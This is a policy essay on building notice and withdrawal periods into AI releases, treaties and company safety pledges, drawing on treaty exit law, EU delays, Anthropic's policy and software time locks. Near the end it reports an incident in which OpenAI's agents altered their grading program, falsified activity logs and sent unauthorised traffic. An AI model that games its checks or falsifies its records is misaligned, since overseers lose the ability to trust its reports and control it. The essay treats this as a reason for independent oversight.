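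A strict approval system could be much more burdensome than a 30-day window. thezvi reported that in May the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared possible AI rules with those of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. thezvi called this the worst option unless the aim was to pause American AI while China continued. His objection applies most strongly to a system that bars any release until the developer proves it safe, and much less to a window that expires after a month unless the government finds a reason to act.

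The best evidence about regulation and delay comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 per cent of the models later in the European Union than in the United States, or withheld them from the EU entirely. The figure for Britain was 7 per cent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain.

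Regulation was probably the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, and other factors, such as a lack of computing power or language support, in nine. The study inferred the causes from public sources and calls its judgements tentative. Companies may also prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that a product was not ready.

The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, particularly uncertainty about whether developers could train models on personal data. No government held the models for a fixed review period. The delays became less common over time, perhaps because companies gained experience and regulators explained how the rules applied. This suggests that unclear rules can cause long delays even without a formal window, and that a short window with a clear standard might cause less delay, though the study did not test that comparison.

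The paper found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release. But the rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a mandatory standstill would do.

Even the serious delays were sometimes partial. Europeans waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus through its web app while it was the highest-ranked model, but European developers could build products with it from the same day as American developers. Users in Britain never had to wait for the highest-ranked model at the time.

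In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. They released some models only to selected organisations, and in June the American order ended access to Fable 5 for users everywhere. The study concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation. A country that hosts the leading developers can delay access for the rest of the world, and users elsewhere have no formal way to object to a review or ask for a longer one.

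## Leaving a promise to hold back

No government can impose a waiting period on another, so states that want each other to slow down on AI have to agree to it. Any of them may later want to leave the agreement, and companies that promise restraint can also change their minds. In both cases, the waiting period needs to apply to withdrawal.

### Why agreements have exits

Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares a treaty's exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments that are unsure how a treaty will turn out are more willing to join it, and to accept demanding terms, if they can leave. But the clause also makes their promises less believable. A government may leave as soon as the treaty becomes inconvenient, or seek better terms by threatening to leave, and partners that expect this put less effort into complying. If leaving is too hard, some governments will never join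 and others will stay and break the rules.

A country that agreed to stop training its largest AI models would want to be able to resume if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. But if it could leave the agreement overnight, its partners would keep their own computers and research teams ready, which would make them more tempted to resume training.

A notice period reduces this problem but still lets a country leave. The other countries learn of its decision before its obligations end, so it gains less of a head start.

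*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied how negotiators write these clauses, using a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer reports that 60 per cent of the treaties had an exit clause, most often with 12 or six months' notice. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) describes a later sample in which 70 per cent of agreements had a withdrawal clause. Only about 6 per cent had no withdrawal clause, no way to suspend obligations and no end date.

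Koremenos and Nau also found that the terms of exit vary with the problem a treaty addresses:

- **Enforcement problems** arise when each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply. Treaties that address them tend to have longer notice periods.
- **Commitment problems** arise when a government fears that it, or its successor, will later abandon a promise it now wants to keep. These treaties tend to have a longer minimum term before anyone may give notice.

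An AI developer that promises restraint has both problems. Its rivals may not hold back, and its own promise may be much harder to keep once it has paid for a finished model. This suggests combining a minimum term with a long notice period.

Long notice periods do not seem to deter states from joining agreements. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental agreements and the states that signed them, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because the notice protected them from their partners' sudden departure, but few agreements had such long notice. States also preferred types of clause that they had signed before, which Peacock and colleagues attribute partly to officials' preference for the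 familiar. The result shows that long notice is compatible with wide membership, but not that lengthening the notice in an AI agreement would attract more members.

### What treaties require before a state leaves

Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows a state to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and say what those events are.

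Lennart Finke compares several such clauses in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. His survey gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty itself requires three.

| Agreement | Notice | Must the state give reasons? | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Three months | Yes | North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
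| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Yes | The United States, which left in 2002 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months, or longer if the state is at war | Yes | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | One year, after three years in force | No | The United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | No | Japan |

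A duty to give reasons for withdrawing does not let the other parties block the withdrawal. Helfer notes that arms-control treaties generally let the departing state judge whether its reasons are good enough. But the other parties can respond to those reasons. If a state says it is leaving an AI agreement because a neighbour is building a large data centre, the remaining members can put pressure on the neighbour and ask the departing state to stay.

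Short notice periods have not led to many departures. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, although the treaty requires only three months' notice. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of the 5,416 agreements he examined. States presumably stay mainly because membership benefits them and leaving would damage their relations with other states. An AI agreement might depend on its notice period more than the NPT does, because a state could gain a great deal by leaving.

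Some treaty obligations continue after a member leaves. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends. An AI agreement could keep inspectors in a member's data centres for some time after that member left. The former member could train any models it liked, but the remaining members would know roughly what it was doing.

### When a state takes back its notice

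The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, so a treaty's notice period can also serve as a cooling-off period.

Two African governments have reversed a decision to leave a treaty during the notice period. Burundi, the Gambia and South Africa all gave notice that they would leave the International Criminal Court, which requires a year's notice, but only Burundi left (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). South Africa gave notice in October 2016 and revoked it in March 2017, after a South African court ruled that the government should have obtained parliament's approval first. The Gambia revoked its notice after an election brought in a new president.

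A court intervened in one country, and voters had replaced the president in the other. In both, the leaders who had decided to leave did not change their minds on their own. Two cases prove little, but they fit Staw's finding that people tend to stand by their own decisions. The year's delay was useful because it gave other people time to act.

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the NPT, during a dispute over inspections of its nuclear sites. This would have taken effect on 12 June, but on 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

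On 10 January 2003 North Korea ended the suspension of its 1993 notice to withdraw from the NPT. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993 and would therefore leave the treaty the next day. The NPT does not mention suspending a notice. If North Korea had in effect revoked its first notice, it needed to give a new one and wait another three months.

The other parties never formally settled whether North Korea had left the treaty. At their next meeting, in 2003, the chairman avoided a decision by taking North Korea's nameplate into his custody. Finke reports that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal and that the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty.

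The missing three months probably made little difference to North Korea's weapons programme. A new notice would have expired in April 2003, and the country first tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Three months could matter more in AI. Finke puts leading Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so a country that left an agreement with one day's warning could gain a large part of that lead before the others began to respond.

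The European Union's Court of Justice answered a similar question in its *Wightman* judgment of 10 December 2018. Britain had given notice in March 2017 that it would leave the EU, which started a two-year period for negotiations. A group of mostly Scottish politicians asked whether Britain could revoke that notice without the other members' consent.

The court ruled that Britain could revoke its notice to leave the EU until a withdrawal agreement came into force or, if there was none, until the two-year notice period and any extension ended. The revocation had to be in writing, unequivocal and unconditional, and Britain had to decide on it through its own democratic process. Britain would then remain a member on the same terms as before. The ruling concerned only EU law, though the court found support for it in the Vienna Convention.

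Revocation would also have ended the withdrawal procedure, so if Britain had later wanted to leave, it would have had to give notice again and start a new two-year period. Under the same rule, North Korea could not have counted the days of notice it served in 1993.

The Council of the EU and the European Commission opposed a free right to revoke a withdrawal notice. They warned that a state could give notice, bargain for better terms, revoke just before the deadline and immediately give notice again. Helfer lists bargaining power among the main reasons states leave treaties or threaten to. Britain never revoked its notice and left in January 2020.

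A rule for AI needs to specify what happens to the notice period when a party suspends or revokes its notice. Suppose a laboratory announces that it will weaken its safety policy in 30 days, backs down on day 29 after its staff protest, and revives the plan a year later. If the notice period resumes where it stopped, the staff have one day to object. If it restarts, they get another 30 days, but the laboratory can wear them down with repeated announcements. Wearing them down is the smaller danger, because the old policy stays in force during each notice period. Limiting how soon a party may give notice again would reduce it further.

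### Four months for an AI agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* applies these ideas to an agreement between China and the NATO countries that would cap the computing power used to train an AI model. Finke assumes that members could not physically stop each other from exceeding the cap. His proposal has three main parts:

1. The agreement runs for five years. During this time a new organisation works out the conditions under which development could safely continue.
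2. If the members cannot agree on those conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
3. A member may withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

Finke's idea of postponing the conditions comes from the ozone treaties. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer mainly committed states to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. His AI agreement would impose the limits first and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

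The proposal does not specify what happens if the members can agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. If the restraint then lapses, a government that wants it to end only has to block every proposed set of conditions and every extension. Finke himself points out that developers who expect a fixed term to end can prepare to expand when it does.

The four-month figure is based on a hypothetical race. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. A member that wants to stay ahead must be able to leave the agreement in time. Finke cites data from the research organisation Epoch AI showing that the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre took about four months and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months, and he uses the shorter time.

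If b is the outsider's building time, t its training time, d the delay before the member notices and gives notice, and r the time the member needs to train its own model once it is free, the notice period n must satisfy:

n ≤ b + t − d − r

Finke's figure follows if the member notices at once (d = 0) and both countries train equally fast (t = r). The limit is then the building time, which is four months.

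Changing these assumptions can shorten or lengthen the longest workable notice. If the member takes two months to discover the construction and decide to leave, it falls from four months to two. If the outsider needs 12 months to build, it is ten months even with that delay. The four-month record may also be a poor guide to a gigawatt site. It probably refers to xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which was initially much smaller than a gigawatt. The company built it in 122 days inside a disused factory.

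Building time matters less if the cap is low. Finke adopts the kind of limit proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform that many in a month. An outsider could install them in an existing data centre and exceed the cap without building a new one, so even four months' notice might be too long to protect a member. Finke acknowledges that the notice period would have to change if building became faster, or if members could monitor and limit other countries' computing power.

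His calculation also covers only one purpose of notice, letting a member out before an outsider overtakes it. The other purpose is to protect the remaining members from the country that leaves, which may be the United States or China, with far more chips and experience than any outsider. Longer notice is better for this purpose, and four months is short compared with existing treaties. Finke notes that it is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's study.

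Notice protects the remaining members less if the departing country can use the time to prepare. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Its designers worked on the much larger *Yamato* during the notice period, and shipbuilders laid the keel in November 1937, less than a year after the treaty ended. A cap that covered only training runs would let a departing country build data centres, buy chips and prepare data for four months, then start training on the day the cap stopped applying to it. The remaining members would need a standstill duty that covered these preparations.

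The two purposes therefore need different notice periods. An agreement could allow a quick exit when inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to exceeding the cap, and require a year or more of notice in other cases, similar to the 12-month exit in the proposal with the cap of 10²⁴ operations.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and on disputes over withdrawals from other treaties. But the naval treaty had a withdrawal clause, and Japan used it as soon as the minimum term allowed, so the treaty is better evidence for a long minimum term than for leaving the clause out.

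### Anthropic's pledge to pause

When a company promises to hold back, usually no other party can insist that it keep the promise. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, included a pledge to pause. Under the version of 24 February 2026, the pledge no longer applies when the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

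Anthropic's main argument was about competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it said, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It gave three further reasons:

- Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds.
- Governments had been slow to regulate, although Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage them to.
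- One company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Protecting model weights from the most capable states, for example, would probably require a government's help.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

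Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* that he welcomed the greater openness. But he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. He also saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

Anthropic's point about tests is somewhat persuasive. A company that must stop when a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to interpret unclear results as safe, and a less rigid policy may let its staff describe the risks more honestly. The competition argument is harder to accept as a reason for dropping the pledge, because such a pledge has to withstand competition and would be unnecessary if pausing were easy.

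Since 2024, the old policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without adequate protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to regulate.

Lawyers call this kind of provision an escape clause. It lets a party set aside some obligations, usually for a limited time, without leaving the agreement. Trade treaties have long had such clauses, and Helfer reports that governments used the main one 150 times between 1950 and 1994. An escape clause suits a company with one dangerous competitor better than a full exit, because the promise still applies to later models after the emergency.

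Escape clauses have a weakness too, because the least accountable parties may not use them. Helfer describes a study of human rights treaties between 1976 and 2007, which found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to invoke escape clauses. Unaccountable governments had less need to ask for an exception, and when they did suspend rights, they generally did not say which ones. Likewise, a company watched closely by staff, investors and journalists may declare an exception openly, while a more secretive company may ignore its policy without saying so.

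Nine months after weakening its pledge, Anthropic postponed its next training run, so it evidently could hold back without a binding promise. But nobody outside the company could have relied on the delay in advance, and a rival deciding whether to wait as well needs to know what Anthropic will do next time.

### How much notice companies must give

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic also promised to publish changes before they took effect, but set no minimum notice period. The February version took effect on the day the company announced it, so employees and customers had no time to object while the old pledge was still in force.

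OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, because it does not specify how much notice the company must give the public before relaxing its requirements in response to a competitor. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, broadly those with annual revenue above $500m, to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change, so the law does not require advance notice.

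Under this rule, a developer could apparently weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the weaker version on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. The law forbids materially misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, which makes it harder to hide the change before then. But once the developer has released a model's weights, the explanation comes too late to affect that decision.

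Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, notice also comes after the decision, but sooner. Signatories give the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The code gives the AI Office no fixed period in which to object before the change applies.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to change a promise rather than break it. A developer that violates its published framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation, while one that rewrites the framework first only has to justify the change. The law does not require any particular commitment to pause, so cautious lawyers may advise against making one. A duty to give notice before weakening a promise could also discourage ambitious promises, unless the law set a minimum that every developer had to meet.

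## How a withdrawal period for AI could be designed

A developer that wanted a withdrawal period for its own decisions would have to build one from parts of older rules. *Who Can Say No?* lists shoppers' 14-day right to withdraw from a purchase among fifty precedents for controlling AI, but instead proposes an independent supervisor inside each laboratory who could stop certain acts. Its rules for such a stop still cover much of what a withdrawal right needs.

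### Starting the clock

A withdrawal period is safer if it starts only when the board has approved the release, the weights are final, and everyone who may withdraw has a working copy of the model. This gives a company in a hurry a reason to hand over the model promptly. The board's vote alone is easy to date, but a company could vote before finishing the model, and most of the period would pass with nothing to examine. Starting with the public announcement would let the company choose whatever date suited it.

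Someone other than the company should record the dates. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that laboratories publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. It predicts that laboratories will manipulate both figures, so it proposes that the supervisor measure the times and keep the raw logs.

### Who may withdraw

Managers can normally cancel a release already, so giving them a formal right to withdraw adds little. The board has the authority, but its members would have to reverse their own vote. Safety staff may notice a fault first, but they depend on the company for pay and promotion. An outside reviewer is free of that pressure but relies on the company for information, and loses nothing if a harmless model is never released.

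Letting the board and an outside reviewer each exercise the right alone guards against more of these failures than giving it to only one of them. The reviewer's independence depends on the terms of the job. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that supervisors be paid from a fund to which all participating laboratories contribute, and that the person who can order a stop not report to the chief executive.

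Safety staff mainly need a quick way to reach whoever can withdraw the decision. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of national AI policy, asks whether evidence of a mistake can reach a body with the power to require a response. *Who Can Say No?* proposes sending a concern to a named senior manager, then the board, then an outside body, with a time limit at each step. In a withdrawal period of a few weeks, each limit would have to be a day or two. The paper also proposes keeping objectors' names out of the public record, so that junior staff could speak up without suffering for it.

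Others may be able to overrule the formal holder of a right. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a share structure under which Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was to elect most of the board. But thezvi reads the company's filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. A board's withdrawal right would be stronger if the company could not replace directors during the withdrawal period.

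### Reasons and appeals

The company's board should be able to withdraw a decision without giving reasons, because the company bears the cost, but an outside reviewer should have to justify a withdrawal because someone else bears the cost. The reviewer could be required to show credible evidence, though not proof, of a serious harm that the developer could not stop after release.

*Who Can Say No?* says a contract must settle what evidence a stop requires and how long the stop lasts, though the paper gives no figures. It also proposes a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and a fast right of appeal. If someone overrides a stop, the supervisor would publish that person's name and reasons.

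The paper also proposes recording and reviewing the supervisor's decisions not to act. It gives the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest one. A written explanation for inaction would at least show whether a reviewer had weighed the evidence.

The paper proposes judging reviewers by whether their decisions were reasonable given the evidence available at the time, not by how they turned out. Otherwise reviewers would learn to withdraw every release, because nobody can see whether a release that didn't happen would have caused harm.

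The paper acknowledges that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could escape a contract by leaving it, restructuring or moving the work abroad. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business, but according to the paper, binding unwilling laboratories will probably require a law.

### What a software time lock does

The standstill duty should forbid publishing the weights, giving outsiders copies they can keep, and using the model to train its successor. It should allow isolated tests and a hosted preview. Software can enforce part of this duty.

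Blockchains, which are shared ledgers that can hold money and run programs, already use programs called time locks to delay important actions. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* describes how one works:

1. A proposer schedules an exact action, such as a payment, and a timer starts.
2. Until the timer runs out, nobody can carry out the action.
3. Someone with the role of canceller can delete it at any point before it happens.
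4. After the timer runs out, someone with the role of executor can carry it out.

If a proposer schedules a cancelled action again, the timer restarts. The time lock holds the money and the permissions, so users cannot make the payment themselves. Anyone who wants to shorten the minimum delay has to schedule that change and wait out the existing delay.

A newer design, described in OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference*, adds a deadline for carrying out the action. Once the deadline passes, the action can only be cancelled. The software identifies each action by a fingerprint calculated from its exact contents, so a changed action counts as a new one with its own timer.

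An AI company could give a time lock sole control of the account through which it publishes models, and schedule the release of a specific file, identified by its digital fingerprint. This would stop a manager from publishing early through the official account, but an employee with another copy of the weights could still release them elsewhere. OpenZeppelin warns of a similar gap, in which someone with the right permissions creates a second lock with no delay and sends the action through it.

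Delays also protect people more easily on blockchains, where users who dislike a decision have time to take their money out. People affected by a published AI model have no similar way to leave, so a delay can protect them only if someone can cancel the release. This makes the choice of canceller more important. scarbs.xyz's *GovernorTimelockExecution Component*, the documentation for software that lets a voting system control a time lock, calls it "very risky" to appoint extra proposers or cancellers. An outsider who could cancel every release without giving reasons or allowing an appeal could close a company down.

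### Expiry and changes to the model

At the end of the period, the release should go ahead only if the reviewer confirms that the agreed tests are finished. The company would list the tests before the period began, so that nobody could drop an inconvenient test later. The reviewer could extend the period once, for a fixed time, if a result was still unclear. The approval should lapse if the company does not use it soon after the period ends, because test results become a less reliable guide over time to what people could do with the model.

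Any change to the weights should restart the withdrawal period. Otherwise the public may receive a version that nobody has tested, as could have happened with Mistral Large 4. But staff might leave a small fault unfixed to avoid waiting another month, so the reviewer could allow a shorter second period for a narrow repair after repeating the most important tests. A change to a filter on the hosted preview need not restart the period, because people who download the weights will not receive the filter.

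### Contracts that keep withdrawal cheap

Firms that agree to merge often sign a contract months before they can complete the deal. The contract lists conditions that must be met first, such as clearance by a competition authority, and lets a party withdraw if they are not met by a set date. It may also set a break fee, a fixed sum that one side pays the other if the deal fails for specified reasons.

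An AI developer could use the same terms with a company that plans to sell the developer's model. The developer's duty to supply the weights would begin only if the withdrawal period ended without a withdrawal. Either side could end the contract if that duty had not begun by an agreed date, and a capped fee would be the company's only compensation.

The fee for withdrawing can determine whether a developer withdraws. Suppose that releasing a harmful model would cost the developer $1bn, and that withdrawing it would cost $40m in lost sales plus the fee (the figures are invented). If the fee is $5m, a developer that cares only about money should withdraw once the chance of harm exceeds 4.5 per cent. If contract penalties raise the fee to $150m, it should withdraw only once the chance exceeds 19 per cent.

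Contracts for computing power are much harder to withdraw from. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, about 80 per cent of the $518bn is money Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay however little it uses. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that if Anthropic spends less than $110bn with Amazon by April 2036, it must pay the difference, and that it can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach. A decision to hold back a dangerous model would not be grounds for cancelling. By contrast, Anthropic can cancel most of its agreement with xAI, which is worth up to $84.5bn, with 90 days' notice.

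By November, Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9bn, much of it spread over the years to 2045. Observer reports that $70.7bn was due in the year to September 2027, or about $194m a day, whether or not the company releases anything.

Withdrawing a single model costs less than these payments, because the company owes them anyway and can use the computers for other work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared resource and has more demand than it can serve. A company in that position could use the freed computers to sell more access to its older models. A developer with one main product and no customers waiting is under more pressure. It should try to negotiate a right to postpone payments after a safety withdrawal, though suppliers would charge for it.

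Announcing a launch date makes withdrawal harder, so a developer should say only that it may publish the weights after testing. It should also refuse funding that depends on meeting a release date.

### An illustration: 28 days before publishing weights

A hypothetical company plans to publish the weights of a new model. Its board and an outside reviewer can each withdraw the release, though the reviewer must give reasons. The company can appeal to a panel of three experts, who have eight days to decide, and it cannot publish the weights in the meantime.

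| Day | What happens | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The board approves the release. The company fixes the weights and gives the reviewer a copy. | The clock starts |
| 1 | A hosted preview opens. Customers hear that the weights may follow. | None |
| 6 | Users complain that a filter blocks harmless medical questions, and staff repair it. | None, because the weights have not changed |
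| 14 | The reviewer reports that 11 of 18 agreed tests are finished. | None |
| 19 | A tester retrains an isolated copy for $3,000. It completes 14 of 20 steps in a simulated attack on a hospital network, compared with two for the hosted version. | The tester must tell the reviewer and the board within a day |
| 21 | Managers object that the tester gave the model hints, and that a rival's open model completes nine steps. | None |
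| 22 | The reviewer withdraws the release and publishes a summary of the reasons. | The company may not publish |
| 23 | The company appeals. | The panel has until day 31 |
| 28 | The period ends. | Nobody can start a new withdrawal, but the company still may not publish |
| 30 | A second team repeats the test without hints, and the model completes 12 steps. The panel upholds the withdrawal. | The approval ends |

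Ordinary users in the preview found the overcautious filter, but they could not have found the danger that the retraining test revealed, because they had no way to retrain the model. A company that relied on the preview alone would have reached day 28 unaware of the danger.

The managers' objections deserved an answer because hints can exaggerate what a model can do by itself, and a release adds less danger if people can already download something similar. The panel therefore had to consider what the three extra steps involved. In this example, they included deleting the hospital's backups, which would make an attack much harder to recover from. If the steps had been trivial, the panel could reasonably have sided with the company.

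If it had done so, the company would have had 14 days to publish before it needed another vote. After losing the vote, it can keep the hosted service open and try to make the model harder to retrain. A new version would start a new withdrawal period. If the worrying result had arrived on day 27 instead, the reviewer would have needed the extension to repeat the test.

### The same design for training and internal use

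Some clauses need to change for other decisions, mostly because of when each one reaches its point of no return.

| Clause | Open-weight release | Training run | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock starts with | Final weights | A final plan for data, computing power and security | The first saved copy good enough for the work |
| Main evidence | Tests of the model, including retrained copies | Results from earlier models and a security inspection | Tests in isolation |
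| The standstill forbids | Giving anyone a copy to keep | Starting the run | Connecting the model to company systems or using it on a successor |
| The clock restarts after | Any change to the weights | A large increase in computing power or a new training method | A new version or a new kind of task |
| At expiry the developer may | Publish within 14 days | Train up to an agreed checkpoint | Use the model for a few tasks |

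Before a training run, the reviewer can judge only the plan, so a single long withdrawal period at that point would waste time. The developer should instead have a short period at the start and further periods at agreed checkpoints, when there is a partly trained model to test. Withdrawing at a checkpoint costs little only if the developer has other work for the machines. A developer that withdraws must still secure or delete the saved copies of the model.

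Internal deployment needs the strictest starting point, to close the gap that Anthropic's 14-day rule may leave for copies saved before training ends.

A withdrawal period also requires a practical way to reverse the decision. Tran argues that a choice stays open only while an alternative is technically, contractually and organisationally feasible. A laboratory would have to keep its previous model running, keep the right to use any outside tools that went with it, and make sure staff could still work without the new model. Staff should also label the new model's output so that they can find and remove it later.

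The model must not keep that record itself. *Who Can Say No?* notes that OpenAI's agents changed the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs during the July incident. It recommends that a separate system record what agents do, and that each agent have a named owner and an expiry date. The expiry date is especially useful during a withdrawal, because a forgotten agent might otherwise keep using a model everyone thought the company had switched off.

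### A period in which nobody looks

A company could follow every rule above and still learn nothing if the reviewer is busy or does not understand the results. Requiring the reviewer to confirm that the tests are finished prevents them from ignoring the tests entirely, but they could still sign without reading the results carefully.

OpenAI's July incident shows that even attentive staff can need more than a month to understand a warning sign. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A 28-day withdrawal period that started when they first saw the traffic would have ended about a month before the audit, and one 14-day extension would not have been enough. When a warning sign is still unexplained, the safer rule is to let the approval lapse and make the company apply again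 once it has an explanation.

The paper also proposes that laboratories show that someone has used or tested their power to stop, or admit that nobody has. A company could schedule a fake release and time how long the reviewer takes to cancel it. That would test the mechanism but not the reviewer's judgement. To assess judgement, testers could hide a known fault in a copy of a model and see whether the reviewer finds it.

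The number of withdrawals is a poor measure of success, since a high number may reflect either careful review or bad work beforehand. *Who Can Say No?* proposes counting the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. Trivial challenges can easily inflate this figure too, so the reviewer should also publish examples.

### Withdrawal as a bluff

Easy withdrawal also makes it easier for a laboratory to bluff. It could approve an open-weight release that it never intended to make, wait for customers to postpone deals with its rivals, and cancel on day 27. The rivals might shorten their own tests to keep up, which could make everyone less safe.

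Suppose fooling a rival is worth $50m and the only cost is the $5m break fee. The bluffing laboratory does not lose the $40m in sales from the earlier example because it never expected them. The bluff is profitable if the rival has more than a 10 per cent chance of believing it. A $30m fee would raise that threshold to 60 per cent, but it would also discourage honest withdrawals, which would make financial sense only if the chance of harm were above 7 per cent, rather than 4.5 per cent.

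Restricting repeated withdrawals does less damage. After withdrawing an approval, the company could have to wait 90 days before approving the same model again, unless the reviewer confirmed that the company had fixed a particular fault. A board that withdrew twice in a year could have to explain its reasons to the reviewer in confidence. A public register of approvals and withdrawals would help rivals learn which announcements to ignore.

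Laboratories can also bluff by promising a pause and cancelling it once a competitor has stopped. This is another reason to require a waiting period before a laboratory can withdraw from such a promise.

### Waiver by habit

Some waivers are reasonable. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw that a new model can repair, waiting a month could do more harm than releasing the model. But a company under pressure will consider many releases urgent, and each exception makes the next one easier to request, so after a few years the period might apply only to releases that nobody wanted to rush.

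The American rule on doorstep sales limits waivers by requiring buyers to describe the emergency in their own handwriting. A similar rule for AI could require a company to state who would be harmed by waiting and why a smaller release would not help them. The board and the outside reviewer would have to sign the waiver. A rival's launch would not count as an emergency. The waiver would cover only the people and tasks it named, and would expire after a few days.

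Open-weight releases should have no waiver. In nearly any emergency the company can help faster through a hosted service.

The company must also be unable to waive the rule by rewriting it. OpenZeppelin applies the existing delay to any change in the delay. If AI companies did the same, a board that wanted to shorten the period from 28 days to seven would have to wait 28 days, during which the reviewer could object. This works only if the existing delay is longer than zero, and OpenZeppelin's newer software allows a minimum delay of zero.
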